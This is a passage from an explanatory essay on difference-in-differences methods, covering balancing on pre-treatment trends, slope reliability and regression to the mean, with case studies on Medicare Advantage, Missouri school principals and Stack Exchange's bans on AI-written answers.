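In the scenario without overlap, the true slope was exactly −0.2 for every comparison unit and 0 for every treated unit. No comparison unit was a suitable match for a treated one, but the algorithm could still find weights because errors made the measured slopes vary. With independent errors, the slope of a line fitted to four readings has a standard error of about 0.45, so many comparison units appear flat or rising. When measured slopes follow a normal distribution, entropy weights that shift their average by $k$ standard deviations multiply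 the effective sample size by $e^{-k^2}$. Here $k$ is about 0.45, which leaves 82% of the original effective sample size. An analyst who checked this figure and a histogram of the measured slopes would probably conclude that overlap was fine.

Balancing generally removed less of the bias in this scenario, and some bias remained even as the autocorrelation approached 1. However, entropy balancing combined with the straight-line regression was approximately unbiased at every level of autocorrelation, even though overlap had failed completely. Cefalu and colleagues had not expected this exception.

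Cefalu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to double robustness, which Zhao and Percival proved for entropy balancing. Double robustness means that a correct outcome model can be enough by itself. In the simulation, both the regression and the units' paths were linear in time. The regression wrongly gave both groups the same slope, but Cefalu and colleagues suggest that it may only have to be right for the comparison group, because the aim is to estimate the average effect on the treated. They add that this explanation still needs theoretical support for difference-in-differences models.

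The form of the regression may also partly explain the result. The straight-line version has no term for a change that affects both groups after the intervention, so it predicts the treated units' fifth reading by extending a common line. Weighting gives the comparison group the treated group's past slope, which brings that line closer to the treated group's own path. Because the simulated paths are straight, extending the treated group's own line would give the right answer even without a comparison group.

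Real outcomes don't always follow a straight line. Suppose flagged requests are flat in both groups for four months, and in the fifth month an outage lowers them by 3 everywhere. If both groups carry equal total weight, a least-squares fit of the straight-line regression estimates an effect of −2 for a filter that did nothing. The version with period effects correctly estimates 0. Because crazes and outages are common on platforms, the good result without overlap doesn't justify ignoring overlap there.

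### Curved paths

In a third scenario, each unit's path had its own curvature, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per squared period among the comparison units. By the fifth period, one standard deviation of extra curvature makes a difference of 0.05 × 5² = 1.25 from a typical unit, which is larger than the standard deviation of the errors. The researchers left out matching here and compared entropy balancing on fitted straight-line slopes with entropy balancing on first differences, the changes between neighbouring readings.

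With the straight-line regression, both forms of balancing removed only a little of the bias. With period effects, both removed more, and balancing on first differences did better than balancing on slopes. The bias from balancing on first differences approached zero as the autocorrelation rose. When the regression included a quadratic curve in time, both forms were approximately unbiased at every level of autocorrelation, even though a straight line doesn't describe the paths accurately.

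The quadratic regression had the advantage of matching the equation that generated the data. An analyst with real platform logs won't know the right equation, so the results with period effects are probably a better guide. They favour first differences when paths curve and the readings contain little short-lived noise.

### The reliability of a fitted slope

Balancing worked better in these simulations when the slopes were easier to measure. Reliability expresses this as the share of the variation in measured slopes that is real. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, give a formula for it, which they credit to Willett:

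$$r=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2/S},\qquad S=\sum_{j}(t_j-\bar t)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the true slopes, $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single reading, and $S$ measures how widely the readings are spread over time. For $n$ readings one period apart, $S=n(n^2-1)/12$. The formula assumes straight paths and independent errors.

With a slope standard deviation of 0.2 and an error variance of 1, as in the simulated comparison group, the true slopes have a variance of 0.04. Four readings give $S=5$ and an error variance of 1/5 = 0.2 for each slope, five times the true variance. The reliability is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. It rises quickly with a longer history:

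| Periods before the change | $S$ | Error variance of the slope | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 42 | 0.024 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 143 | 0.007 | 0.85 |

The number of units does not appear in the formula. A platform that adds a million accounts gets a million more slopes, each as noisy as before. The extra accounts make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the bias from unreliable slopes. More users help if the unit of analysis is a community or a country, because each measurement then averages over more people.

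Lengthening the history improves reliability more than taking readings more often. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* (Vidal-Piñeiro, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) found that extending the follow-up between brain scans raised reliability substantially, while adding scans within the same period did comparatively little. The formula gives the same result here. Four monthly readings have a reliability of 0.17. Taking seven equally noisy readings over the same three months raises it only to 0.22, while spacing four readings two months apart raises it to 0.44. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) also found greater reliability and less bias when analysts matched on several past outcomes. However, a line fitted to a whole year will average over crazes that began and ended within it.

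Single accounts can be much noisier than the simulated units. If an account makes an average of 4 flagged requests a month at random times, each monthly count has a variance of about 4. If the true slopes varied as much as in the simulation, the reliability of the estimated slopes would be about 0.05 after four months and 0.59 after twelve.

Autocorrelation raises reliability because an error that stays the same in every period shifts the whole line up or down without tilting it. With four readings, the effect is small until the autocorrelation is very high. Reliability is still about 0.17 at an autocorrelation of 0.5, 0.39 at 0.9, and 0.86 at 0.99. To check that reliability was what mattered, Cefalu and colleagues fixed the autocorrelation at 0.5 and varied the error variance from 0.01 to 1. Bias reduction again increased with reliability, and the results were very similar.

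An analyst can estimate reliability from the logs. In the simulation with independent errors, the comparison units' measured slopes have a variance of about 0.24. The scatter of the readings around their fitted lines implies an error variance of 0.2, which leaves 0.04 for real differences in slope.

### How noise weakens the correction

Entropy balancing matches measured slopes, but what happens next depends on the real ones. Suppose that real slopes and errors both follow normal distributions. Comparison units with a measured slope of $d$ then have an average real slope of

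$$m_0+r(d-m_0),$$

where $m_0$ is the comparison group's average slope. Weighting moves the average measured slope from $m_0$ to the treated group's average, $m_1$, but it moves the average real slope only to $m_0+r(m_1-m_0)$. It closes a share $r$ of the gap. If units continue along their real slopes, it also removes a share $r$ of the bias.

In the earlier example with three groups of accounts, flagged requests in the comparison groups had been rising by 0, 2 and 4 a month, and in the treated accounts by 3. After the filter, the treated accounts' requests fell by 1, and the true effect was −4. Now suppose that half the variation in the comparison accounts' measured slopes is noise. Accounts that seemed to be rising by 0, 2 and 4 were really rising by 1, 2 and 3 on average. The entropy weights therefore predict a rise of

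$$0.116\times1+0.268\times2+0.616\times3=2.5$$

instead of 3. The weighted estimate is −1 − 2.5 = −3.5, halfway between the unweighted estimate of −3 and the true effect of −4.

This calculation requires a baseline reading that the analyst did not use to fit the slopes. Suppose instead that the analyst fits each line to four monthly readings with independent errors, then measures the later change from the fourth. An account whose fourth reading is too high by chance then has both a steeper measured slope and a starting point that is too high. With four readings, an error of 1 in the slope goes with an average error of 1.5 in the last reading. The weighted group's measured slopes are too steep by 0.5 on average, so its starting point is too high by 0.75 and it appears to rise by only 1.75. The estimate becomes −1 − 1.75 = −2.75, which is further from the truth than the unweighted −3. When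 the analyst uses the fourth reading both to fit the slopes and to measure the later change, weighting reduces the bias only if the reliability is above 0.6.

The simplest remedy is to fit the slopes to earlier readings and keep the last reading before the filter as the baseline. Using the average of all four readings as the baseline also works when errors are independent, because the error in a fitted slope is then unrelated to the error in the average. An ordinary least-squares regression with period effects effectively uses this average as its baseline.

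An analyst could shrink the noisy slopes towards their average before balancing them, which in this example would replace 0, 2 and 4 with 1, 2 and 3. Because the noise had exaggerated the overlap, the analyst could then match the treated accounts' average of 3 only by putting all the weight on the fastest-growing group.

### Cheaper care for chronically ill Medicare patients

Cefalu and colleagues then applied the method to Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In 2017 the government began letting insurers in some states offer cheaper or additional care to patients with certain chronic conditions, in the hope that they would use more of the care that prevents costly complications. Nine insurers joined in the first year, with 45 plans in Indiana, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, according to RAND's official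 evaluation, *Evaluation Report of the First Three Years (2017–2019) of the Medicare Advantage* (Eibner, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2020). The government called the programme a test, but the insurers volunteered for it, so it was not a randomised trial.

The treated group consisted of eligible patients in the participating plans, whether or not they used the benefits. Eibner and colleagues report that about 60% of eligible patients participated, but only 24% to 31% did where insurers first required them to do something, such as join a care-management programme. The estimates therefore include many people who received no benefits, and the effect on those who did was probably larger.

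The comparison patients came from similar plans in ten states where the programme was not available. The evaluators preferred these to plans that had declined to join in states where the programme was offered, because their interviews suggested that the insurers that declined were more cautious. Similarly, in platform studies, users in a country where a filter is not available may be a better comparison group than users who opted out of it.

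Cefalu and colleagues used patients with complete records from 2014 to 2017, which left 39,570 treated and 36,588 comparison patients. They balanced the two groups on the changes in annual visits from 2014 to 2015 and from 2015 to 2016, and on baseline characteristics including age, disability and a score for expected health-care needs. The treated patients were somewhat sicker, with an average score of 1.80 against 1.58 for the comparison patients.

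In histograms of each patient's slope in primary care visits, only a handful of the treated patients lay outside the comparison patients' range. Weighting reduced the effective size of the comparison group by only 4% for primary care and 5% for specialty care. These results are encouraging, but they rely on measured slopes, each fitted to only three annual counts. The treated patients averaged 4.9 primary care visits in 2016. If a patient's visits vary randomly around that number, the slope has a standard error of about 1.6 visits per year. Chance alone could have produced much of the overlap in the histograms, as it did in the simulation without overlap.

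The estimates are in extra visits per patient per year, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Unweighted | Entropy balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care visits | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Specialty care visits | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |

The effects are small, at about 3% of the treated patients' earlier primary care visits and 1% of their specialty visits. For specialty care, weighting nearly tripled the estimate and produced an interval that excluded zero. The unweighted interval included zero, so an evaluator who relied on it might have concluded that the programme had no effect.

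This shows that weighting can change a conclusion, but not that the weighted estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many visits these patients would have made without the programme. The intervals allow for sampling error but not for a failure of persistence. It is also unclear how much of the change came from balancing trends, because the same weights balanced the patients' health and other characteristics.

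The increase in the primary care estimate from 0.12 to 0.16 after weighting is also puzzling. Before weighting, the comparison patients' visits had been rising more slowly than the treated patients' visits, so weighting had to favour comparison patients whose visits had been rising faster. If those patients had kept up their faster growth in 2017, the weighted comparison group would have gained more visits than the unweighted one, and the estimated effect would have shrunk.

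One possible reason is regression to the mean. Some comparison patients may have had unusually many visits in 2016 and then returned to normal, as in the example that gave −2.75. Another possible reason is that balancing the health score gave more weight to sicker patients, whose visits may have changed differently. The weighted estimate could still be right if the treated patients' earlier rise was just as temporary, but it is too high if their rise would have lasted.

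The pre-trend test does little to distinguish between these possibilities. Cefalu and colleagues found clearly different trends before weighting (p < 0.001) and no detectable difference afterwards (p ≈ 1), but the weights were designed to remove the difference. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) describes a related adjustment that also makes such a test pass mechanically.

The official evaluation used different samples and models and estimated increases of 0.14 primary care visits (0.10 to 0.18) and 0.19 specialist visits (0.12 to 0.27). In this analysis, weighting did not fully align the trends in specialist visits. The test statistic for a difference in trends fell from 326 to 53, but the test still decisively rejected parallel trends. One likely reason is that the evaluators' count model compares percentage changes, while the weights balanced changes in the number of visits. For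 hospital admissions, the groups passed the test before weighting but failed it afterwards, so Eibner and colleagues used the unweighted comparison.

The estimated effect on specialist visits depends heavily on the comparison group. Eligible patients' specialist visits fell from 9.7 in 2016 to 9.4 in 2017. The evaluation found a positive effect because it estimated that visits would have fallen further without the programme.

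The evaluators decided against reweighting for their survey of patients' experiences. Five of the eleven measures failed the pre-trend test because scores in the participating plans rose in 2015 and fell back in 2016. The evaluators could not tell whether care had improved for a year or the survey had happened to reach more satisfied patients. They treated the pattern as random variation, kept the unweighted comparison and interpreted the results with caution. This seems right, since weights that match a chance spike may add bias instead of removing it.

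The Medicare data lack a benchmark, but the earnings study in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* had one from a randomised experiment. Entropy balancing did well in that study when the forecasts were trained on later outcomes. Results were less encouraging when the forecasts used only data from before the programme, although the available history was short and the paper had to use one-year forecasts for outcomes three years ahead. These weaker results are probably more relevant to a platform, because balancing on past trends also uses only earlier data.

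## School principals in Missouri: when matching on past outcomes adds bias

Choosing comparison units by their past outcomes can bias an estimate that would otherwise be correct. Daw and Hatfield (2018) showed this in simulations of an intervention that had no effect. When the two groups started at different levels but moved in parallel, difference-in-differences without matching gave the correct estimate of zero. Matching treated units to comparison units with similar past levels biased the estimate. The bias was larger when the groups' levels were further apart and when each unit's outcomes were less correlated over time.

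The cause is regression to the mean. Suppose the accounts in one group average 40 flagged requests a month, those in another average 20, and neither average is changing. The operator gives the first group a filter that does nothing. The unmatched estimate is the first group's change minus the second's, 0 − 0 = 0, which is correct.

Now suppose the analyst tries to remove the gap by keeping only comparison accounts that had about 40 flagged requests last month. Some of these accounts do average 40, but others just had a busy month. If half the variation in the comparison accounts' counts is noise, the selected accounts' true average is 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 30. They fall from 40 to 30 the next month, while the treated accounts stay at 40 because their good and bad months cancel out. The matched estimate is (40 − 40) − (30 − 40) = +10, so a filter with no effect would appear to cause 10 extra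 flagged requests per account, and a filter that prevented 10 would appear to have no effect.

Both groups can regress towards their own averages if the analyst also drops treated units that have no good match. Garrido, a health-policy researcher at Boston University, gives the example of a hospital counselling programme for bereaved spouses. The spouses offered counselling were less satisfied with the hospital beforehand, so matching keeps the most satisfied of them and the least satisfied of the comparison spouses. Satisfaction in each set then moves back towards its own group's average, so the counselling seems to have lowered satisfaction.

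These false effects can easily look statistically significant. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (Illenberger, Small and Shaw, 2019) simulated one treated unit and 40 comparison units with no treatment effect, and used a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. With a large gap in levels and independent errors, the false positive rate was 29% after matching on past levels and 40% with a synthetic control. The synthetic control did worse because it averages over many units, which makes the estimate less variable without removing the bias.

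### Why the Missouri researchers matched

Bartanen, Grissom and Rogers (2019) used data on 2,400 Missouri public schools to study what happens to pupils' maths scores when a principal leaves. They reported that "parallel trends do not hold between treatment and comparison schools", even after allowing for fixed differences between schools. They argued that whatever drives principals away may also be harming the school, so scores may already be falling before the principal leaves.

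They therefore matched schools on six years of past scores and on seven characteristics, including enrolment, the share of pupils receiving free lunches and the principal's experience. They estimated that losing a principal lowered the next year's maths scores by about 0.035 on the study's scale.

If the schools' scores really were on different paths, an unmatched comparison would be biased, but Daw and Hatfield had shown that matching could introduce bias too. In *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, Ham and Miratrix worked out which bias was likely to be smaller.

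### A model with a hidden trait

In their model, each school has a hidden trait $\theta_i$ that doesn't change, such as how well it adapts to a new curriculum. Leaving out the observed characteristics, its score without a change of principal is

$$Y_i(0,t)=\alpha_t+\beta_t\theta_i+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is common to all schools, $\beta_t$ is the trait's effect on scores in year $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is independent noise. The trait's effect may change over time. For instance, adaptability may matter more if the state rewrites its tests.

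Let $g$ be the treated schools' average trait minus the comparison schools' average. With one year before the change and one year after, the gap in average scores would go from $\beta_{\text{pre}}\,g$ to $\beta_{\text{post}}\,g$ even if no principal left. The bias of the unmatched estimate is therefore

$$(\beta_{\text{post}}-\beta_{\text{pre}})\,g.$$

It is zero if the trait's effect stays the same, however different the schools are.

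Matching on the past score makes the two groups' starting scores equal, so there is no longer a starting gap to subtract. If matching also made the trait equal, this would do no harm. But some comparison schools match the treated schools' scores only by luck, so matching closes just a share $r$ of the gap in the trait. The remaining bias is

$$\beta_{\text{post}}\,g\,(1-r),\qquad r=\frac{\beta_{\text{pre}}^2\sigma_\theta^2}{\beta_{\text{pre}}^2\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma^2},$$

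where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait within each group and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This $r$ is the reliability of the past score as a measure of the trait.

To compare the two biases, write $s=\beta_{\text{pre}}/\beta_{\text{post}}$ and divide both by $\beta_{\text{post}}\,g$. The unmatched bias becomes $1-s$ and the matched bias becomes $1-r$. Matching therefore does at least as well when

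$$r\ \ge\ 1-|1-s|.$$

Suppose the gap in the trait would be worth 10 points after the change:

| $s$ | Bias without matching | Bias with matching, $r=0.5$ | Bias with matching, $r=0.8$ | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |

When $s=1$, parallel trends hold and the unmatched estimate is unbiased, so matching can at best equal it, and only if the past score contains no noise. When $s=0.99$, the unmatched bias is so small that matching needs a reliability of 0.99 to do as well. When $s=0.7$, the trait's effect has grown enough that matching helps with a reliability of 0.8, though it still hurts with a reliability of 0.5. The same rule applies if the trait's effect shrinks, so $s=1.3$ requires a reliability of 0.7, just as $s=0.7$ does. If the trait's effect changes sign or falls by more than half, matching always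 helps.

Matching on several past years raises the reliability because the noise partly averages out. If one year's score has a reliability of 0.5 and the trait's effect is stable, two years give 0.67 and three give 0.75.

### A close call in Missouri

The trait is hidden, but Ham and Miratrix could estimate $r$ and $s$ from the comparison schools. They first removed the part of the scores that the seven characteristics predicted. If the trait had the same effect in the last two years before the change, any difference between a school's remaining scores in those years must be noise, so these differences give an estimate of $\sigma^2$. Subtracting that estimate from the variance of the remaining scores in each year leaves the variance due to the trait.

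The six past scores together had an estimated reliability of 0.937, and the estimate of $s$ was 0.936, so the rule favoured matching by 0.001. Ham and Miratrix resampled the schools to check how stable this result was, and the rule favoured matching in 53% of the samples. They also applied the rule to each of 12 years separately, and it favoured matching in seven.

Ham and Miratrix concluded that the original researchers' decision to match probably reduced the bias and made the estimate more credible. This conclusion is well supported for matching on school characteristics, which they estimate cut the bias by 0.012, about a third of the reported effect. In their model, matching on characteristics generally helps because it removes the characteristics' own contribution to the bias, but it can hurt if that contribution was offsetting the hidden trait's.

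The evidence for matching on past scores is much weaker. Ham and Miratrix estimate the extra reduction in bias at 0.0027, but their formula takes the absolute value of the difference between the two biases, so as written it would count a year in which matching *increased* the bias as a reduction. Putting their average estimates into the bias formulas gives a bias of about 0.004 with or without matching on past scores. Ham and Miratrix note that their method tends to underestimate reliability if the trait's effect was changing before the principal left, so the case for matching may be somewhat stronger. Either way, the choice probably made little difference to an estimate of −0.035.

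Matching on only one year of scores would have left a bias of about 0.018, half the size of the reported effect. A combined reliability of 0.937 over six years implies about 0.71 for a single year, far below the 0.936 that the rule requires.

Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, extended the model to cover variance as well as bias. Matching on characteristics discards comparison units, which can make the estimate noisier. But in their model, matching on past outcomes as well always gives a lower variance than matching on characteristics alone, partly because the estimate no longer subtracts a noisy starting value. They recommend choosing the method with the lowest mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

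Ge and Ham applied this to a study of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform that had introduced payments for content creators. Matching on both characteristics and past outcomes did best, and the unmatched estimate was biased towards zero. However, when a platform compares millions of separate accounts, there is usually very little variance to reduce, so the choice depends almost entirely on bias.

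### Balancing trends instead of levels

Cefalu and colleagues agree with Daw and Hatfield that analysts shouldn't balance past levels. They argue that balancing trends is different as long as slopes vary within both groups, and they say this variation is the key difference between their simulations and the more pessimistic work. If every comparison account is really growing by 2 requests a month, the ones that seem to be growing by 3 just had unusual readings, and their measured growth will fall back to 2. If the real slopes vary, some accounts really are growing by 3, and weighting can give them more influence.

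This is a good answer to the objection about levels, because a constant gap of 20 requests between the groups doesn't affect anyone's slope. In the example with the useless filter, both groups have an average slope of zero, so entropy balancing would leave the weights almost equal and the estimate close to zero.

The simulation results are consistent with this. In Illenberger and colleagues' simulations, matching on levels raised the false-positive rate to 29%, while matching on fitted slopes under the same conditions kept it at 5% or 6%. No unit in those simulations had a real trend, so this result shows only that matching on slopes is safe when there are no trend differences to correct. Daw and Hatfield found that when the groups differed only in their trends, the unmatched estimate was already biased, and matching on past trends did not add to that bias.

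When the groups' real slopes differ, measured slopes also regress to the mean, so balancing noisy slopes removed only part of the bias in the earlier calculation. Matching on levels can do worse, creating a bias where there was none, because it removes the starting gap from the calculation. Balancing slopes keeps that gap, so under the assumptions of that calculation, including a separate starting reading, it can only shrink the bias.

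Cefalu and colleagues accept much of this, saying that completely unreliable slopes remove no bias and that balancing noisy first differences may introduce a bias like the one Daw and Hatfield described. In *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes*, Lindner and McConnell (2019) studied matching on both past levels and past trends, using claims data from Oregon's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes). In most of their scenarios, the bias grew as the random errors became more variable.

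Noise is also hard to recognise in a short history. In Garrido's counselling example, a comparison spouse's satisfaction may fall before the death because grief has already begun, in which case it may stay low. It may also fall by chance and recover by the next survey, but the slope is the same in both cases.

### Why the reason for treatment matters

In an editorial accompanying Daw and Hatfield's article, Ryan pointed to results in which matching on past levels seemed to reduce bias. Ryan, Burgess and Dimick (2015) had earlier simulated an imaginary policy using data on the quality of care in US hospitals. In some of their scenarios, hospitals with higher past performance or faster improvement were more likely to get the policy. Garrido reports that after the editorial, Daw and Hatfield ran more simulations and traced the disagreement to the assignment rule, meaning how units came to be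 treated.

Matching on past outcomes relies on its own assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes once the analyst takes past outcomes into account (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021, *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*). Whether this is true depends on why some units were treated and others weren't.

The earlier example of noisy slopes shows how much this matters. Flagged requests from the comparison accounts seemed to grow by 0, 2 and 4 a month but really grew by 1, 2 and 3. The treated accounts had a measured average slope of 3. Their flagged requests fell by 1 after the filter, and the weighted estimate was −3.5.

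Suppose first that the operator filtered accounts because of a lasting trait, such as belonging to a community that shares tips for evading the rules. The operator never looked at the measured slopes, so the errors in those slopes average out across the treated accounts. These accounts really were growing by 3, and without the filter they would have risen by 3. The true effect is −4, and the estimate is too small.

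Now suppose the operator chose accounts from the same population because their *measured* slopes were high. Some of the treated accounts got the filter only because of a few unlucky readings. Treated accounts with measured slopes of 0, 2 and 4 were really growing by 1, 2 and 3, just like the comparison accounts. On average they were growing by 2.5, and they would have risen by that much without the filter. The true effect is therefore −3.5, which equals the estimate.

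The average slopes and the later changes in the logs are the same in both cases. Under the second rule, noise adds no bias because both groups regress to the mean by the same amount. The analyst can even use the last reading as the starting point, since its error is equally large on average in both groups.

This only works if the analyst balances the same measurement that the operator used. If the operator acted on last week's growth and the analyst balances a slope fitted to four months, the treated accounts will still have had unusually bad luck in the last week, while the weighted comparison accounts may not have. The analyst also needs accounts with similar slopes that didn't get the filter for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on how many accounts the operator could process at once.

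As a rough guide, Garrido suggests that matching on past outcomes may reduce bias if someone picked individual units from one population because of their past results. It may add bias if the treatment covered a whole population, such as a state, and the comparison units come from another. An automatic limit on accounts with fast-growing abuse is closer to the first case, and a regulator's order that blocks a service in one country is closer to the second. Many platform decisions probably involve both, because staff may notice a spike in the data and also know something about the users behind it.

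### Temporary peaks and dips

Selection on recent outcomes is well known in studies of job training. In 1978, the economist Orley Ashenfelter observed that people's earnings had often fallen shortly before they entered training programmes, a pattern economists now call Ashenfelter's dip. Many people sign up because they have just lost a job, and some of them would soon have found another one anyway. In a simple before-and-after comparison, their recovery looks like an effect of the training.

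A safety restriction is more likely to follow a peak in flagged requests. Suppose the treated accounts had 20, 20, 20 and 32 flagged requests in the four months before a filter and 20 in the month after. Suppose the peak was temporary and the filter had no effect. If the comparison accounts stayed level, the unweighted estimate is (20 − 32) − 0 = −12.

Balancing fitted slopes can make this worse. A line fitted to the treated accounts' four readings rises by 3.6 a month, so the weights may favour comparison accounts that were climbing steadily at that rate. If those accounts rise by another 3.6, the estimate becomes −15.6. Balancing first differences instead favours comparison accounts that also jumped by 12 in the last month. If their jump was also temporary, they fall back to 20 and the estimate is correctly zero. If they jumped because new users had arrived and stayed, they remain at 32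 and the estimate is −12 again.

Ham and Miratrix assume that schools lose their principals because of lasting traits, so their rule doesn't cover selection on chance deviations in past outcomes, which they leave to future work. If one bad year of test scores pushed some Missouri principals out, schools that had an equally bad year but kept their principals would be a good comparison group. Matching on past scores would then be more useful than the rule suggests.

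The analyst could also take the starting value from before the peak. In the example, the treated accounts then start and end at 20, and the estimate is zero. But if the rise to 32 would have lasted without the filter, the filter prevented 12 flagged requests per account, and the estimate misses the whole effect. The treated accounts' readings are the same whether or not the rise would have lasted, so the best available evidence may be how long similar peaks lasted in earlier months, when there was no filter.

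## Stack Exchange's bans on AI-written answers

Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities run by volunteer moderators. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and five days later moderators of the network's main programming site, Stack Overflow, banned answers written with it. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), users had posted thousands of such answers, many of which looked right but were wrong, and the volunteers could not check them fast enough. The company let each community set its own rule, and 18 had banned AI-written answers by April 2023.

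The bans resemble a natural experiment because only some communities adopted them, and the timing was partly chance. The moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend imposed Stack Overflow's ban. On Server Fault, a community for system administrators, a moderator announced a ban in *ChatGPT answers not permitted* before the site had discussed it. But moderators were also reacting to a surge in AI-written answers. If the surge was about to subside anyway, the bans came at a temporary peak, where balancing fitted slopes can make an estimate worse.

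### Fifteen communities with bans and 85 without

Ma, He, Li and Wu studied the bans in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, using data from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023. They matched communities on eight characteristics: age, questions per day, answers per question, the share of questions answered, deleted answers, views per post, average answer score, and whether the topic was technical. They measured the activity variables between 1 November and 5 December 2022.

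They used these characteristics to estimate each community's probability of adopting a ban. They then applied kernel matching, which compares each treated community with a weighted average of untreated ones that had similar probabilities. This left 15 treated and 85 comparison communities, each with 19 weekly readings.

To check that the bans had reduced AI-written answers, Ma and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and counted those it rated more than 90% likely to be AI-written, which made up 3.6% of the total. Treated and untreated communities had similar rates before the bans. Afterwards the rate fell sharply in the treated communities and rose slightly in the others, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

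Detectors make many mistakes. Server Fault user user162327, apparently a Stack Overflow moderator, wrote that the detectors' unreliability had been obvious "since about week 2 of this crisis". If a detector wrongly flags the same share of human answers everywhere, these errors cancel out in the comparison. However, some moderators used detectors to decide what to delete. Deleting flagged answers lowers the flagged share even if people wrote some of them, so this check probably overstates how much AI-written text disappeared.

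The table below gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Estimates for the number of questions are on a log scale, so 0.13 means a rise of roughly 13%. Estimates for the share of questions that received an answer within eight hours that the asker accepted are in percentage points. The "staggered" columns use a different estimator, which allows for the bans starting on different dates.

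| Communities | Questions, standard | Questions, staggered | Accepted answers, standard | Accepted answers, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.130 (0.047) | 0.070 (0.069) | −3.3 (1.5) | −2.3 (3.2) |
| Technical | 0.060 (0.078) | −0.001 (0.099) | −0.7 (1.5) | 3.8 (2.8) |
| Non-technical | 0.224 (0.046) | 0.168 (0.081) | −6.7 (2.5) | −11.4 (5.0) |

In the standard regression, the bans raised the number of questions by about 13% and cut the share of questions that promptly got an accepted answer by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the 16% average. Both effects were concentrated in non-technical communities, such as those about culture or the arts. The number of answers per question hardly changed (−0.006 on a log scale, with a standard error of 0.027).

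Ma and colleagues suggest that people asked more questions because they expected human answers, and that contributors then took longer to answer without help from AI. Questions in the non-technical communities did become longer and more subjective after the bans. Still, the increase of two questions a week is surprisingly large. A typical community in the sample received about 15 questions and 15 answers a week, so at a rate of 3.6% the detector would flag about one answer every two weeks. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to have produced that increase. Either the detector missed most of the AI-written answers, the announcement itself attracted people, or something else was raising the number of questions in these communities.

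The comparison communities also had rules on AI-written text. Stack Overflow notes that even sites that allow such text must treat it as someone else's work and reference it. The estimates therefore measure the effect of a ban relative to this weaker rule, not to no policy at all.

### Staggered adoption

Communities adopted their bans on different dates, a pattern economists call staggered adoption. This can bias an ordinary difference-in-differences regression because it may use communities that already have a ban as a comparison for those that adopt one later.

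Suppose a ban raises a community's weekly question count by one in its first week, two in its second, and so on. Community A adopts a ban in week 3 and community B in week 6, and their counts would otherwise stay constant. Between weeks 5 and 6, B gains one question from its new ban, and A also gains one because its ban's effect is still growing. Comparing B with A gives an estimated effect of 1 − 1 = 0, even though B's ban added a question.

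Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) developed an estimator that avoids such comparisons. It groups communities by the date of their ban, compares each group only with communities that have no ban yet, and averages the results. Ma and colleagues used this estimator for the staggered columns in the table. Across all communities, it gave no significant effect on either outcome, and the estimated increase in questions shrank from 0.130 to 0.070.

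The bias from staggered adoption probably doesn't explain much of this fall, because 85 of the 100 communities never adopted a ban during the study, so comparisons like the one between A and B carry little weight in the standard regression. Noise seems more likely. In its usual form, the staggered estimator measures every change from the last week before the ban, whereas the standard regression uses all the earlier weeks. If a community gets an average of 15 questions a week, arriving at random times, chance alone makes the weekly count vary by about 26%. Averaged over 15 treated communities, that variation in the starting week alone gives a standard error of about 0.07, which is as large as the one reported.

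The 95% interval for the staggered estimate runs from about −0.07 to 0.21, so it includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.130. The 13% increase could still be real, but the evidence for an effect across all communities is weak because the result loses significance under a reasonable alternative estimator.

The evidence is stronger for non-technical communities, where both estimators gave significant effects in the same direction, but the size of these effects remains very uncertain. For the share of prompt accepted answers, which started at only about 20%, the staggered estimator's interval runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a fall of about 21.

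Ma and colleagues also used two methods to predict what the treated communities would have done without a ban. One, Gardner's two-stage method, estimates community and week effects using only observations with no ban in force, then subtracts those effects from the treated observations. The researchers report that both methods supported their conclusions.

### Differences before the bans

Ma and colleagues also compared the two groups in each week before the bans. They found no significant differences in the last eight weeks, but the number of questions differed significantly in several earlier weeks. The researchers consider these earlier differences less worrying because they showed no consistent pattern and the typical treated community had only about five weeks of data before its ban.

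Few communities contribute to these early estimates, because a community can have a reading nine weeks before its ban only if it imposed the ban at least nine weeks after ChatGPT's release. One unusual site can therefore produce a significant difference.

But the communities that waited longest to impose a ban are also the only ones with enough history to show a gradual divergence. Because the study ends in early April, all measurements from more than eight weeks before a ban fall within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. The groups may therefore have responded differently to ChatGPT itself. The lack of significant differences closer to the bans is only mildly reassuring, because such tests often miss a real gap.

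### Studies that found fewer questions

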